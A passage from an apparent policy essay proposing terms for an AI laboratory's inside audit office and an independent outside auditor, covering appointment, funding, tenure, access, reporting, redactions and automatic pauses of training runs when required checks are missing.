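The following terms would keep both chances in the formula high and make it hard for the laboratory to interrupt the flow of evidence. No laboratory has quite this arrangement.

| | Inside office | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The board's independent directors | A regulator or independent body, from a list of qualified organisations |
| Who pays | The laboratory, from a budget fixed for the whole term | A fund that all the large laboratories pay into |
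| Term | Five years for its head, not renewable | Five years, with staff changing in stages |
| Who can end it early | The board, for listed reasons only | The body that appointed it |
| Access | A standing login to launch records, logs and internal messages | The inside office's evidence and its own read-only login |
| Where it reports | The board and the outside auditor | The board, the regulator and the public |

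The laboratory should not choose the outside auditor, for the same reason that factories in Gujarat should not have chosen theirs. Finding someone else to pay the auditor is harder. Auditors in other industries often may not earn more than 10% or 15% of their fees from one client, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below that limit with so few clients. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors.

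Until a common fund exists, nonprofits could fund the work with their own money. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic has discussed this arrangement for pilot projects. The laboratory would not pay its auditors, but donors may not want to support dozens of them indefinitely. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model".

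If the head of the inside office serves one fixed term that cannot be renewed, they have no reappointment to hope for. The outside auditor's staff should change a few at a time, so that newcomers can learn the systems from people who already know them.

A laboratory can protect its inside auditor better than Congress can protect an inspector general. *Trump v. Slaughter* does not apply to private employers, so a company can sign a contract that allows dismissal only for listed reasons. If the board breaks the contract, it should have to pay the auditor for the rest of the term. It should also have to explain the dismissal to the outside auditor and the regulator, because a wealthy company might decide that removing a troublesome auditor was worth the money.

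The inside office should send its launch records and serious findings straight to the outside auditor. Managers should see each finding at the same time so they can correct mistakes, but they should have no power to hold it back. Anyone at the laboratory should also be able to contact either overseer directly. Mikita Balesni, one of the three employees OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that former co-workers feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Staff with that fear are unlikely to contact an evaluator unless a written rule clearly allows it.

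**Access and security clearance.** The outside auditor needs its own login so that it can check the inside office's evidence against other records. The laboratory has good reason to want background checks on everyone with access, but if it ran them itself, it could reject the evaluators it feared most. The body that appoints the auditor should therefore vet the staff, and the laboratory should be able to object in writing to a particular person. Gomez and colleagues also suggest limiting how long a login lasts and how quickly someone can take information out. A waiting period before evaluators move to a rival laboratory would add protection.

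The laboratory will sometimes refuse access anyway. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses without a good reason, as financial auditors do. In the invented case, if the laboratory withheld its network records, the auditor would report that it could not confirm that the model had been cut off from the internet. Withholding the records would then also damage the laboratory's reputation, though perhaps less than the records themselves would have.

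The outside auditor should decide what its report says, and the laboratory should be able to request redactions from the public version. Khan recommends giving a regulator the full report and having someone independent settle disputes over redactions. The laboratory could also have a short, fixed period to fix a security weakness before the auditor describes it publicly.

METR (2026) is a useful example of how to show readers what changed in a review. METR reviewed part of an Anthropic report on the risk of its models automating AI research, then revised the review because it expected Anthropic to change the report. It published both versions, with an appendix explaining the differences, and promised another review if Anthropic's final changes affected METR's opinion.

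Khan distinguishes detecting a failure from deciding what to do about it, and warns that detection alone does not bind a company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings do not affect a company's decisions.

The laboratory could adopt a rule that automatically pauses a run if a required check is missing, until someone completes the check or a named executive signs an order to continue. The order goes to the board, the outside auditor and the regulator the same day, and the board has to reply in writing within a week. Letting the auditor make the laboratory's safety decisions would be a poor solution, because it would later have to audit its own choices.

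The rule also has to cover an overseer who is slow to respond. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law would require a government evaluation before a company releases one of the most capable models, but the company could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. Khan suggests a limited extension instead, since evaluators are most likely to be late when they have the most to examine. For a paused training run, the extension might be only two or three days.

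The manager in the invented case could still get the run restarted on Monday without the check. But an executive would first have to sign an order authorizing this, and the regulator would have a copy that evening.
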